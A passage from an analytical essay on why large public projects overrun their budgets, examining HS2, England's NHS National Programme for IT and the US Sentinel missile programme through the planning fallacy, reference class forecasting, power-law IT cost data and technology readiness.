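Weak oversight explains why nobody corrected the estimates in time, but not why they started too low. One possible explanation is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to assume the best case when forecasting their own projects and ignore how similar projects turned out. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in the 1970s.

Kahneman's favourite example was a school textbook he wrote with a team in Israel. The members guessed that they would need about two years. One of them, an expert on school curricula, then recalled that about 40 per cent of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Although he already knew this, his own guess had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The team carried on and finished after eight years.

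HS2 shows signs of the same mistake. By 2020, officials knew that earlier estimates had failed and raised the figures substantially, but Lovegrove calls their changes incremental adjustments to an existing picture. They added to HS2 Ltd's plan when the immature design and the company's record should have made them doubt it. A post on an LSE blog suggests that an unadjusted estimate can act as an anchor that policymakers hesitate to move far from, even when they try to correct for optimism.

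Strategic misrepresentation means deliberately understating a project's cost or overstating its benefits to get it approved. Railway promoters have an obvious motive to do this, and HS2 shows how a low estimate can protect a project once building has begun. In 2020 the department calculated that the London to Birmingham line would return £1.20 of benefits for each pound of further spending. Had the department used today's far higher costs, the figure would have been 30 to 40 pence. Despite those costs, it now estimates that completing the line would return between £1.50 and £6.40 for each pound still to be spent.

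HS2's benefit-cost ratio has improved because Treasury rules exclude money already spent and count the avoided cost of cancellation as a saving. HS2 Ltd estimates that cancelling would cost between £33 billion and £58 billion, mainly to make sites safe and compensate contractors. If finishing a project costs 50 and abandoning it costs 40, the net cost of finishing is only 10, and modest benefits can justify it. The calculation is a reasonable guide to what the government should do next, although the cancellation costs are highly uncertain. It also means that promoters who win approval with too low an estimate may keep their project after the true cost emerges.

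A motive alone does not establish strategic misrepresentation. An investigator would also need to find people who believed a higher figure and concealed it. Lovegrove found no reason to doubt the integrity of the civil servants involved, though his review concentrated on them and not on HS2 Ltd's managers. The timing of the increases also fits deception poorly. The upper estimate rose by two thirds between 2013 and approval in 2020, when a dishonest promoter would have wanted it low. In 2024 it was still far too low, and HS2 Ltd did not know how much it had built. Fear of cancellation could have kept the figures down even then, but ignorance seems a more likely explanation.

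Selection can produce overruns without any optimism or dishonesty, as in the earlier example of the nine roads. The effect is stronger when a government picks one project from a long list. Suppose ten projects would each cost 100, and honest engineers estimate each cost with normally distributed random errors that have a standard deviation of 20. The estimates are right on average, but the lowest of the ten will be, on average, 1.54 standard deviations below the true cost, or about 69 (100 − 1.54 × 20). A government that builds the project with the lowest estimate can therefore expect to pay 100 for something priced at 69, an overrun of about 45 per cent.

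This is close to the average overrun for rail, but the match depends on the numbers chosen for the example. With five projects and a standard deviation of 10, the overrun would be 13 per cent. With 20 projects and a standard deviation of 30, it would be 127 per cent. In practice, true costs also differ between projects, which weakens the effect because the project with the lowest estimate will often be one that really is cheap. But governments also compare benefits, so the winning project's benefits are likely to be overestimated too.

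Selection can explain why an estimate is too low when a project is chosen, but that is only part of HS2's problem. After that, new unbiased estimates should correct the error and then be about as likely to fall as to rise. HS2's upper estimate rose at all five revisions in Lovegrove's series. If the first rise corrected a selection error, unbiased estimates would have about a one in 16 chance of rising four more times in a row. That figure probably overstates the evidence of bias, because governments tend to publish a new estimate when the old one has failed. But the missed work and the unfinished design point to errors in the estimates, and of the three explanations the planning fallacy fits the evidence best.

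### Reference class forecasting

A planner can correct a low estimate without knowing which of these causes produced it. Reference class forecasting does this by using the record of comparable finished projects, as in the calculation for Hong Kong's roads. Kahneman and Tversky's work supplied the idea, and Flyvbjerg turned it into a procedure for infrastructure. It has four steps:

1. Choose a reference class of finished projects that resemble the new one. The class has to be large enough to show a spread of results but narrow enough for its members to be comparable.
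2. For each finished project, calculate the cost overrun from the estimate at the stage the new project has now reached.
3. Rank the overruns, decide what risk of exceeding the budget is acceptable, and find the percentage that would have covered the corresponding share of past projects.
4. Add that percentage, called the uplift, to the new project's estimate, after removing any contingency the estimate already contains.

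Suppose a ministry has an estimate of £10 billion for a new railway and data on ten comparable lines, whose overruns were −5, 0, 10, 15, 25, 35, 45, 60, 90 and 200 per cent. An uplift of 25 per cent would have covered five of the ten, so the new railway has roughly an even chance of staying within a budget of £12.5 billion. Engineers call this the P50 estimate. An uplift of 60 per cent would have covered eight of the ten, so the P80 estimate is £16 billion.

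Planners have to remove contingency from an estimate before adding the uplift, because the uplift is meant to cover the same unexpected costs. The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* explains that its rail uplifts are based on a comparison of final costs with estimates that exclude contingency. Earlier budgets also included a reserve, so an uplift of 20 per cent does not mean that they were 20 per cent too low.

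The method works for all three causes because they also affected the finished projects. Optimistic engineers estimated those projects, promoters exaggerated the case for them and governments selected them, so their overruns already include all three effects. The correction fails if the new project differs from the earlier ones in any of these respects. A promoter who knows that officials will add 60 per cent can also lower the starting estimate to offset the increase.

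The method's performance is harder to judge. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, a review of developments since 2004 for Britain's transport department, reports that conventional methods, such as computer simulations of a project's own list of risks, have accurately estimated the median or most likely cost, yet the projects that used them still had large overruns and delays. Using past outcomes should therefore improve the reserve for bad results more than the central forecast.

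The results of the English road schemes that Chapman studied improved in the years after the department published its guidance on optimism, which is somewhat encouraging, though better management may account for much of the improvement. A proper test would check whether about 80 per cent of projects with P80 budgets stayed within them, and whether those budgets were more accurate than conventional methods would have produced. The English record doesn't provide such a test, and neither do the Hong Kong uplifts, which came from projects that were already finished.

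### Why HS2's allowance was too small

HS2's planners took optimism into account. The Treasury and the transport department both had guidance on the subject, as the Institute for Government's *HS2* notes, and the department used reference class forecasting to set the project's contingency. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *Was HS2's estimate honest or just affordable* reports that the consultancy Oxford Global Projects supplied the analysis. In January 2020, officials told the prime minister, the chancellor and the transport secretary that the contingency would absorb the cost increases seen in 70 to 75 per cent of comparable projects.

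HS2 has since far exceeded that budget. This alone does not discredit the method, because about a quarter of projects with such a budget should exceed it. Stewart argued that the department had chosen figures that were too low. A higher percentile would have provided more money, but a percentile indicates only how often budgets will be exceeded, not by how much. In the example of ten railways, a budget at the 70 per cent level would be £14.5 billion. The three lines that exceeded it would have needed £16 billion, £19 billion and £30 billion.

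The larger problem was the estimate to which the department added its allowance. The allowance is a percentage, so if the estimate leaves out a fifth of the work, the allowance is a fifth too small as well. Because the percentage is based on the overruns of past projects, whose estimates also left out work, it covers a normal amount of omission, but not a design much less complete than theirs were at the same stage. If Wild is right about how immature HS2's design was, the department was comparing it with projects whose designs were further along when their owners committed to build.

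Lovegrove concludes that nobody could have made such a comparison reliably in 2020 with information of that quality, and that the statement about 70 to 75 per cent risked giving ministers a false sense of security. The reference class was also a poor match because HS2 was larger than almost any project in the record and designed for higher speeds than other railways. He recommends telling ministers plainly whether officials have low, medium or high confidence in an estimate, as intelligence agencies do. In 2020, officials would have had to say that their confidence in the budget was low. The advice did warn that costs might rise further, but it gave little indication of how far.

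The allowance was also based on the assumption that HS2 Ltd would control its spending about as well as the builders of comparable projects. The company itself attributed almost a quarter of the cost increase since 2020 to inefficient delivery. A reserve can pay for poor productivity but doesn't prevent it, and managers may feel less pressure to cut costs if they know the money is there.

The range announced in May 2026 has no stated probability. Wild told the Transport Committee that it is wide enough to contain the P50 and P80 estimates, which HS2 Ltd plans to complete by April 2027. He has better information than his predecessors had in 2020, because workers have finished 60 to 70 per cent of the civil engineering and the company now knows what it costs to move a cubic metre of earth. But the top of the new range is only 17 per cent above the bottom, while each of the last three revisions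 raised the upper estimate by more than 20 per cent.

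## The NHS computer programme and how one fault spreads

The National Programme for IT was meant to give every patient of England's National Health Service (NHS) an electronic record that hospitals, family doctors and community clinics could all read. The government launched it in June 2002 and announced in September 2011 that it would break up the programme. As with HS2, the government committed itself before the design was mature. HS2's cost estimates kept rising, but the forecast cost of the NHS programme hardly changed after 2006. Instead, fewer hospitals received a system than planned, and the systems could do less than planned.

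### Five contracts in under a year

NHS organisations used to buy their own computer systems. *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2006), a National Audit Office report, describes the thousands of different systems and configurations that resulted. They came from hundreds of suppliers, and few could exchange records. Hospitals lost test results and repeated X-rays, and doctors treated patients without knowing their history.

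The Department of Health decided to buy centrally instead. It ordered national infrastructure, including a broadband network and the Spine, a group of applications that controls who can log on, carries messages between systems and holds a summary of each patient's record. It also ordered national services for booking appointments and sending prescriptions. The most ambitious part of the programme was the detailed care record, a full medical history kept in new systems at hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices across the country.

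For the detailed records, the department divided England into five regions and awarded a ten-year contract for each in 2003 and 2004. Accenture won two regions, and BT, Fujitsu and Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) won one each. The contracts were worth about £5 billion in total, according to the National Audit Office's follow-up report, *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011). Suppliers were to install basic systems almost everywhere by the end of 2007 and complete them by 2010.

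The National Audit Office was impressed at first. In 2006 it praised officials for signing all the programme's main contracts in under a year, when the contract for a single large privately financed project took 27 months on average. Competition had cut £6.8 billion from the bidders' initial prices, and suppliers would be paid only once a system worked.

The same report contains signs of the trouble ahead. The department had put off most of its consultation with NHS staff until the buying was largely done, partly to avoid raising hopes it might not meet. The contracts set dates only for the first phase, because there was no engineering basis for setting later ones. Suppliers had therefore accepted fixed prices for systems that had no firm timetable after the first phase and that users had had little say in.

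### A standard system for hospitals that differed

The original plan was to install a standard system in a standard way at every acute trust, the type of NHS organisation that runs general hospitals. Even a basic installation was a large job. To replace the administration system at Morecambe Bay's three hospital sites, staff trained 2,000 users, transferred 511,000 patient records and converted the underlying data over one weekend.

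Hospitals needed more tailoring of the system than the plan allowed for. In 2009 the department told the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, that this was one reason for the delays. It had already disagreed with Fujitsu over who should pay. Fujitsu wanted extra money for what it called new requirements, while the department maintained that most of them were repairs needed to make the system usable. Both positions are understandable if the parties agreed a price before they knew what hospitals needed.

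The department ended Fujitsu's contract in May 2008, after ten months of negotiations, and the failure soon affected other parts of the programme. Eight hospital trusts were already using Millennium, the system Fujitsu had installed, and removing it would have put patients at risk. Fujitsu, no longer bound by its contract, doubled its charges and received £80 million in the 12 months before BT took over. The department chose BT because it was the only supplier with experience of running Millennium, although the region's acute trusts most often said they wanted the system CSC was developing. BT's new contract covered only 35 of the region's original 90 systems. Its three new hospital installations cost 47 per cent more on average than those in London, or 22 per cent more after a rebate, though BT said it was delivering them differently.

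A different fault spread through the North and the Midlands. Accenture set aside $450 million for expected losses, and its contracts passed to CSC in 2007. CSC's new system, Lorenzo, was so late that hospitals with failing computers could not wait for it. CSC installed 81 interim systems, which its contract required it to replace later.

In December 2009 the department gave up on uniformity and let acute trusts build on their existing systems. This suited the hospitals better, but it brought back the problem the programme was meant to solve. The department estimated that getting the different systems to exchange records would cost at least £220 million.

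Margaret Hodge, who chaired the Public Accounts Committee, said in the UK Parliament's *MPs report on the National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011) that a one-size-fits-all system had "proven to be unworkable". That was true of general hospitals, but BT installed a largely standard system, RiO, at all 37 mental health trusts and community services in London. A general hospital's system may have been much harder to standardise because it has to cover emergency care, operating theatres, maternity and drug prescribing, among other things.

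### What the NHS received

Most of the national systems worked. By March 2011, suppliers had fully delivered the broadband network and the Spine, and the NHS used both routinely. The department said that a system for storing X-rays electronically had raised the share reported on within 48 hours from 40 to 75 per cent. Other services had fewer users than planned. The booking service handled about 52 per cent of first outpatient referrals, compared with the 90 per cent originally expected.

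The detailed care records were much further behind:

| Type of organisation | Systems in the original contracts | Systems in the contracts at March 2011 | Systems delivered by March 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute trusts | 171 | 122 | 19 |
| Mental health trusts | 58 | 56 | 21 |
| Community health services | 152 | 131 | 95 |
| Family doctors' practices | 5,643 | 4,400 | 1,377 |
| Ambulance trusts | 11 | 6 | 6 |

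These figures come from the National Audit Office's 2011 report. The count of 19 acute trusts is uncertain because it includes four in the North, Midlands and East, while the report's text gives ten for that region. The auditors complained that they could not reconcile the department's information with the suppliers'. Many of the delivered systems were also incomplete. None of London's acute trusts yet had the third release of Millennium, which contains most of the functions the programme had promised.

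By then the department and the NHS had spent £6.4 billion on the programme, including £2.7 billion on care records. The auditors concluded that the £2.7 billion was poor value for money. The department disagreed, pointing out that more than half of England's trusts had received systems and that it paid only for working ones.

Payment on delivery protects a buyer from paying for nothing, but less so when the buyer renegotiates. The department removed the ambulance service, more than 1,200 doctors' practices and about half the acute trusts from BT's London contract, yet the price fell by only £73 million, from £1,021 million. Most of the potential saving went on tailoring the remaining systems. Edward Leigh, Hodge's predecessor, had warned in the UK Parliament's *IT in the NHS report* (2009) that taxpayers could still owe suppliers money if trusts decided not to use the care records systems.

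After the programme's "dismantling" in 2011, the Public Accounts Committee found that all the component programmes were continuing under their existing contracts (quoted in National Health Executive's *NPfIT among 'worst contracting fiascos in history'*, 2013). The department could point to no change except new governance arrangements.

No one can calculate the programme's benefit shortfall because the department never set a comprehensive baseline for benefits. According to the National Audit Office's *Review of the final benefits statement* (2013), the department put the benefits up to March 2011 at £2.7 billion, against costs of £6.4 billion. The department forecast benefits of £10.7 billion and costs of £9.8 billion over the systems' whole life. About two thirds of those benefits were still to come, and many depended on installing more systems on time, which the programme had rarely managed.

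### Overruns between zero and 770 per cent

One account puts the programme's cost overrun at 400 to 700 per cent, while the minister in charge said in 2006 that there was no overrun, mostly because the two used different baselines. The MP Richard Bacon recalled in a debate published by Parallel Parliament (2011) that Richard Granger, the programme's first director, announced a cost of £2.3 billion after his appointment in 2002. The main contracts came to £6.2 billion. In 2006 the National Audit Office estimated a total of £12.4 billion over ten years, after adding £3.4 billion of spending by local NHS organisations and smaller sums for central management and later additions.

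The final cost is just as unclear. In 2006 the press reported that the minister, Lord Warner, expected a figure nearer £20 billion, though the agency running the programme said that he had meant all NHS spending on IT. Later official forecasts were £11.4 billion in 2011 and £9.8 billion in 2013. Each combination produces a different overrun:

| Later figure for the total cost | Overrun from £2.3 billion | Overrun from £6.2 billion | Overrun from £12.4 billion |
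|---|---|---|---|
| £20 billion (minister's reported remark, 2006) | 770% | 223% | 61% |
| £12.4 billion (2006) | 439% | 100% | 0% |
| £11.4 billion (2011) | 396% | 84% | −8% |
| £9.8 billion (2013) | 326% | 58% | −21% |

The range of 400 to 700 per cent probably uses £2.3 billion as its baseline. That baseline is misleading because it covered only three years, according to IT Pro's *National Audit Office claims NPfIT ‘falling far below expectations’*, while the later totals cover ten or more. In *Healthy optimism?*, Hoeksma (2006) wrote that the programme would cost double the original price. He was comparing the £12.4 billion with the cost of the contracts alone, which excludes what hospitals spend on training and installation.

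The £12.4 billion covers the right costs, but the auditors described it as an amalgamation of contracts and forecasts, not a budget. The Register (2006) reports that an audit official, Chris Shapcott, traced the figure to appraisals the department made before signing the contracts. If so, the people who approved the contracts had a reasonable idea of the full cost, even if the public did not. More seriously, Bacon alleged that officials had removed a model of the project from the 2002 strategy before publication and so concealed its likely costs and risks. This could be strategic misrepresentation, but the removal alone does not establish the officials' motive.

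If £12.4 billion is taken as the forecast, the programme appears to have cost less than expected. Some of the apparent saving arises because the 2013 figure leaves out future spending on Lorenzo and, as IT Pro reports, the possible cost of the dispute with Fujitsu. The programme also cost less partly because it delivered far fewer systems than planned.

### The power law in IT costs

The NHS programme is one case, and its costs were less extreme than its reputation suggests. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence on IT projects in general. It covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, about half of them from US government agencies and the rest from companies. Both estimated and actual costs were available for 4,677 projects. The median project finished on budget, but the average project cost 1.8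 times its estimate because a minority had very large overruns.

The large overruns follow a power law, a formula for how quickly extreme outcomes become rarer:

P(overrun > x) = (x / x_min)^(−α)

Here x is the actual cost divided by the estimate, so x = 3 means the project cost three times its estimate. The pattern begins at x_min, and the formula gives the chance that a project past x_min will also exceed x. A smaller exponent α means a fatter tail.

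The exponent also determines whether the distribution has a finite mean and variance:

- If α is above 2, both are finite.
- If α is above 1 but no higher than 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. The standard deviation calculated from a sample never settles down, because sooner or later a new extreme case pushes it up.
- If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too, and the average of a growing sample tends to keep rising.

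Flyvbjerg and colleagues estimate an x_min of 2 and an exponent of 2.3 for the probability density, which describes how likely costs are to fall near a given value. The exponent for the probability of exceeding a value is one lower, so α in the formula above is 1.3. The mean is therefore finite and the variance infinite. Using 2.3 in the formula would make a fiftyfold cost appear 25 times rarer than it is.

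To forecast with the formula, a planner also needs to know what share of projects at least double in cost. The paper gives this share as 26.5 per cent but the number of such projects as 495, which is only 10.6 per cent of the sample. The lower figure fits the rest of the data better. With α = 1.3, these projects cost on average 8.7 times their estimate (2 × 1.3 / 0.3). If they make up 10.6 per cent of all projects and the rest are on budget on average, the overall average cost is 1.8 times the estimate, which matches the observed average. With 26.5 per cent, it would be 3.0 times.

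Under the power law, the chance that a project will cost more than 50 times its estimate is 0.106 × (50 / 2)^(−1.3), or about one in 620. Under a normal curve with the sample's mean (1.8) and standard deviation (8.5), it is about one in 140 million. The sample of 4,677 projects contains at least four such cases, while the power law predicts seven or eight and the normal curve none.

This comparison understates the normal curve's error, because the standard deviation of 8.5 already reflects the disasters. A planner with less data would underestimate the risk even more. A survey of 89 projects by Tiwana, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite, found an average overrun of 10.2 per cent and a standard deviation of 46 percentage points. With those values, a normal curve puts a project's chance of tripling in cost at about one in 50,000, while the power law puts it at one in 16.

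The researchers go further and claim that the average overrun for IT projects does not exist. They base this on part of the far tail, where costs exceed roughly seven to 19 times the estimate and the fitted α drops below 1. But their main estimate of 1.3 implies a finite average, very few projects reach the far tail, and no organisation can spend an infinite amount on a project. An average from a few dozen projects can still be far too low, because the sample may not contain a single disaster.

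It is uncertain how well the result applies to megaprojects. The median project in the sample was estimated at $0.7 million and the largest at $594 million, so none had an estimate of $1 billion or more. The worst overrun was on a small job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. The tails for small, medium and large projects did not differ significantly, which makes it more plausible that the pattern extends to larger projects. The true record may also be worse than the data, because the sample excludes cancelled projects and only 29 of the 367 companies the researchers approached agreed to take part.

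An earlier study of larger projects, *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012), examined 1,355 public-sector IT projects with an average budget of $130 million. The typical project met its budget and took 24 per cent longer than planned, but 18 per cent exceeded their budgets by more than a quarter, and the median overrun in that group was 130 per cent. Projects using standard software were more likely to go badly wrong than those using custom software. One possible reason is that standard software can be hard to adapt, as Millennium was to English hospitals.

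### A simulation of spreading faults

Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the fat tail arises because the components of an IT system depend on each other. They compare it to a forest fire started by lightning, where the damage depends on how many other clumps of trees are connected to the one that was struck.

They tested the idea with a simulated project of 300 components, each expected to cost one unit. Of these, 148 have no other components depending on them, 150 have between one and five, one has 25 and one has 75. The simulation picks a component at random and gives it an overrun of between 0.1 and 280 units, with every value equally likely. The same overrun then spreads to each component that depends on it, to those that depend on them, and so on down the chain.

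Suppose a project is planned to cost 300 units, and the first fault adds 100. If nothing depends on the faulty component, the project costs 400 units, an overrun of 33 per cent. If 75 other components depend on it and the fault spreads no further, each of the 76 components costs an extra 100 units. The total is then 7,900 units, about 26 times the plan.

The researchers ran the simulation 5,000 times. The results fitted a power law with an α of 1.5 (defined as in the formula above), close to the 1.3 for real projects. The dependencies are essential to this result. An isolated fault can raise the cost to at most 1.9 times the plan, but the simulated tail starts at 28.7 times, which requires at least 30 faulty components. In the simulation, a chain of faults can thus turn evenly spread individual overruns into a fat tail.

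The simulation does not show that real overruns arise this way. The researchers took the maximum fault of 280 units from the worst overrun in their data and decided in advance how many components would depend on each other. They also assumed that a fault passes on at full strength, though in practice a programmer may need only a small change to accommodate a problem elsewhere. The simulated tail starts at 28.7 times the planned cost and the real one at twice the estimate, so only the slopes are similar. Other causes, such as a poor estimate for the whole system, might also produce a fat tail. Researchers would need to trace how individual faults spread through real projects to tell which explanation is right.

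The simulation also leaves out managers, who might contain a fault. Because its results resemble the real data anyway, the researchers suggest that intervention may do little to limit overruns. That conclusion doesn't follow, since they chose the settings without knowing how strongly real faults spread. A model in which faults spread more strongly but managers contain them effectively could produce the same tail.

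The NHS programme's Spine was much like the component with 75 dependants. Users logged on to many of the programme's systems through the Spine, which also carried messages between them, so a serious failure there could have stopped much of the programme. But the Spine was in routine use by 2011, and the worst problems began in the hospital systems. These problems spread through contracts as well as software. For example, Fujitsu's departure left eight trusts relying on a supplier that could double its charges. Much of the damage never appeared in the programme's cost overrun, because Accenture absorbed some of the losses and many hospitals went without a new system.

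## The Sentinel missile and weapons started before their technology is ready

Sentinel is an intercontinental ballistic missile that the US Air Force is developing to replace the Minuteman III, a nuclear missile that has stood in silos under the Great Plains for more than 50 years. The programme also includes 450 silos, 24 launch centres and about 8,000 kilometres of fibre-optic cable, according to figures from the main contractor, Northrop Grumman, in Interfax's *ВВС США утвердило намеченное на 2027 год первое летное испытание МБР Sentinel*. As in the NHS programme, officials committed to a price before they had settled what they needed. The unsettled part of Sentinel was mostly the ground works.

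### The breach of the legal cost limit

In September 2020 the US Department of Defense gave Sentinel its Milestone B approval. This approval lets a major weapon enter full development before production, according to *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. It comes with a baseline for cost and schedule, so it is comparable to the decision to build a railway. Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026) gives the original cost as $77.7 billion and the original date for a first usable capability as 2029.

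In January 2024 the Air Force found that Sentinel's costs had risen by 37 per cent, Breaking Defense reports. That put the missile over the limit set by the Nunn-McCurdy law, which dates from the early 1980s. The law applies to cost per unit, which is the total cost of development, purchase and related construction divided by the number of weapons. A breach is "significant" when this figure rises 15 per cent above the current baseline or 30 per cent above the original one, and "critical" when it rises 25 or 50 per cent above them, respectively.

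After a critical breach, the Pentagon must cancel the programme unless it certifies to Congress that:

- the weapon is essential to national security
- no cheaper alternative would provide an acceptable capability
- the new cost estimate is reasonable
- the weapon has priority over the programmes that will lose money to pay for it
- its managers are able to control further costs.

By the time the Pentagon certified Sentinel in July 2024, the program's estimated cost had risen well beyond the Air Force's January figure. All per-missile costs below assume 659 missiles, the number given in the Arms Control Association's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review*.

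| Estimate | Total, in $ billion | Per missile, in $ million | Growth since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020, at approval | 77.7 | 118 | – |
| January 2024, Air Force | about 106 | 162 | 37% |
| July 2024, programme left unchanged | about 160 | 243 | 106% |
| July 2024, restructured programme | 140.9 | 214 | 81% |

The cost per missile rose 81 per cent, from $118 million to $214 million. Both figures include each missile's share of the silos, launch centres and cables, so the cost of the missile itself may not have risen by 81 per cent.

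Certification allowed the programme to continue, but it lost its Milestone B approval, and the Pentagon ordered the Air Force to restructure it. According to TWZ's *Problem Plagued Sentinel ICBM Program Will Press Ahead*, the Pentagon had found no cheaper alternative with similar capability. The threat of cancellation is weak when officials consider a new weapon indispensable and the existing one is half a century old.

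After certification, the Pentagon also sets a new cost baseline. If that baseline is $141 billion and Sentinel ends up costing $160 billion, the overrun will be 14 per cent, too small to count even as a significant breach. The cost would still be more than twice the figure officials approved in 2020.

### What the plan assumed about the silos

The Pentagon's review found that the command and launch segment was the largest source of cost growth, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. puts Sentinel intercontinental ballistic missile back on track for 2027 launch*. This segment consists of the silos, the launch centres and the work of converting them from the old missile to the new one. GAO's analysis of the causes is in a restricted report, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the extra $63 billion comes from each part of the programme.

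The 2020 plan was to reuse existing infrastructure in the missile fields. As late as May 2023, the Air Force intended to refurbish 450 silos and 45 of the sites from which crews control them, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Gives Go Ahead to Start Construction of Support Infrastructure for Sentinel*. It also expected to run 80 per cent of the cabling through existing corridors. Reuse must have looked cheaper, since the Air Force already had the silos and the land.

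By April 2025 the Air Force had concluded that most of the silos could not be reused (Korda and Knight-Boyle 2025). Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) gives several reasons: Sentinel is larger than Minuteman III, the old silos contain asbestos and lead paint, and a few tilt because their concrete varies in thickness. A continuing study of cancer among missile crews also influenced the decision, according to Korda and Knight-Boyle.

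Most of this was foreseeable in the sense used earlier. The Air Force chose the new missile's size itself, and lead paint and asbestos are common in structures from the 1960s. A survey of a sample of silos before 2020 would probably have found the tilting too. The Air Force used a decommissioned silo in California in its analysis, according to Defense Daily, but only after the baseline had failed.

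Brigadier General William Rogers, who runs the Air Force's intercontinental missile programmes, told Exchange Monitor that the Air Force had risked designing the silo and launch centre before settling their detailed requirements, in order to save time. "It didn't work the way we had hoped," he said, and the team had to go back and settle them.

The Air Force now argues that new silos carry less risk than converted ones. In a Federal Register notice described in The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos*, it calls the plan to reuse most of the cable corridors "unachievable" and says it could no longer meet milestones because of the conversion of old sites. The new plan requires more land and corridors, though the Air Force can still convert old sites that qualify. A further environmental study should be complete in spring 2028.

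It is unclear how this change will affect the cost, because the $141 billion estimate dates from July 2024, before the Air Force announced the move to new silos. Cabling is probably a small part of the total. Army Recognition's *U.S. Plans $2 Billion Underground Network for New LGM-35A Sentinel ICBM* (2026) puts the underground network at $2 billion. If that covers the whole network, it is about 1.4 per cent of the 2024 estimate.

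### Sentinel's cost and schedule in 2026

The missile is further along than the ground works. In September 2026 engineers stacked a full-size inert missile at a base in California, and the programme said this confirmed that all subsystems were on track for flight tests in 2027 (Stassis, 2026, *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*). But GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that several missile components had problems in ground tests, and that these may lead to design changes and further costs.

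The programme has also changed what it means by "first flight". Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026) reported in February that the first flight was due in March 2028, about four years late. The programme has since brought it forward to 2027, but the first five missiles will now take off from a pad above ground. The first launch from a silo, which is what "first flight" used to mean, has slipped by another two years and should take place between April and June 2030. There is a good case for using a pad first, because engineers will learn how the missile flies without waiting for a silo.

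Software is another risk. Programmers have written about 18 per cent of the code, and GAO found that this had hardly changed since late 2024 because the team had turned to working out the requirements first. More of the code will need nuclear certification than the programme expected.

The Air Force has delayed Sentinel's first usable capability from 2029 to the "early 2030s", and Defense Daily reports late 2033. Minuteman III may have to stay in service until 2050, 14 years longer than planned.

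The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the Air Force planned to finish the restructuring and obtain a new Milestone B approval by the end of 2026. In September, Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that new cost figures were still not ready. The $141 billion estimate is provisional until they are, and GAO says its reliability remains unclear.

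The restructuring also gave one general, Dale White, authority over the whole programme. The Air Force expects this to speed up decisions that used to pass through several organisations in turn. The Army Corps of Engineers will manage some of the ground works instead of Northrop Grumman. In August 2026 the Corps and the Air Force formed a task force for this work, initially with 18 people, according to Eurasia Review's *Sentinel ICBM Program Gains Momentum*. The programme is also building a full-scale prototype silo and a trial stretch of fibre-optic cable. These may be more promising than the management changes, because they should reveal what construction involves before the Air Force repeats it hundreds of times.

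### Technology readiness

Sentinel is one of 104 programmes in GAO's July 2026 assessment, which covers the Pentagon's most expensive weapons. The Pentagon plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion on them, excluding classified programmes and the cost of keeping the weapons in service. Major programmes are now expected to take just over 12 years on average from their start to a first usable capability. That average will probably rise, because it leaves out six programmes that don't yet have a new date. The 43 programmes that have already reached a first usable capability took about 11 years.

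GAO attributes many of the delays to immature technology. Engineers rate maturity by technology readiness level, from 1 to 9. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principle. At level 4, a component works in a laboratory, and at level 6, a prototype works in conditions that resemble real use. At level 7, a prototype works in the actual operating environment, and at level 9, the finished system has worked on real missions. GAO considers a technology mature at level 7, or at level 6 for satellites, because testing in space is difficult.

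The Pentagon has a rapid route for weapons that it can prototype or field within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that GAO reviewed entered this route with immature technology, some of it at readiness level 3 or 4. The number may be higher, because eleven programmes started without identifying which technologies they depended on. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that none of seven earlier rapid programmes that began with immature technology was ready for production or use at the end. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter entered with all its critical technologies at level 7 or above and reached full production within five years.

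The comparison is suggestive, but the programmes differ in difficulty as well as readiness. The F-15EX is a new version of an aircraft that has flown since the 1970s, while some of the slow programmes are developing missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The harder projects would probably have taken longer even if their managers had waited for the technology to mature. The figures do show that setting a five-year deadline doesn't make a level 4 technology mature in that time.

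The ratings can also be disputed. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* reports that the programme office for a new Army air-defence missile judged some technologies less mature than the contractors had reported. Officials suggested that the contractors may have interpreted the definitions more loosely. A contractor that wants the work to go ahead has a reason to interpret them that way.

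Sentinel also entered development too early by GAO's standard. More than five years later, only four of its 15 critical technologies are mature. But a stricter rule on technology readiness would not have prevented the problem with the silos, because engineers have built concrete structures of this kind since the 1960s. The planners did not know enough about the condition of the old silos or the requirements for the new ones, which technology readiness ratings do not cover.

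### Why late discoveries become rework

A programme can save time by developing, designing and building at the same time, which defence planners call concurrency. But if engineers discover a fault in a part late, designers must revise the components that connect to it, the factory must retool, and mechanics must repair the weapons already delivered.

Suppose a factory builds four aircraft a month while pilots are still testing the first ones. After 18 months, the pilots find a fault that costs $5 million per aircraft to repair. The factory has built 72 aircraft by then, so the repairs cost $360 million. If the chance of such a fault was 50% at the start, the expected cost of building during testing was $180 million. An air force should accept the risk if having the aircraft 18 months earlier is worth more than $180 million to it.

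Overlap can therefore be sensible, and it succeeded in the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. But it can go wrong if managers underestimate the chance of a serious fault, for the same reasons that they underestimate costs, or if a fault cannot be repaired at a reasonable price.

The US Army could not fix the faults in its augmented-reality headset, IVAS. The Army produced almost 10,000 headsets of the first two versions with little evidence from realistic tests. Soldiers found them hard to wear and no better than their existing equipment. After seven years of development, the Army is putting the headsets into storage and starting again with new prototypes.

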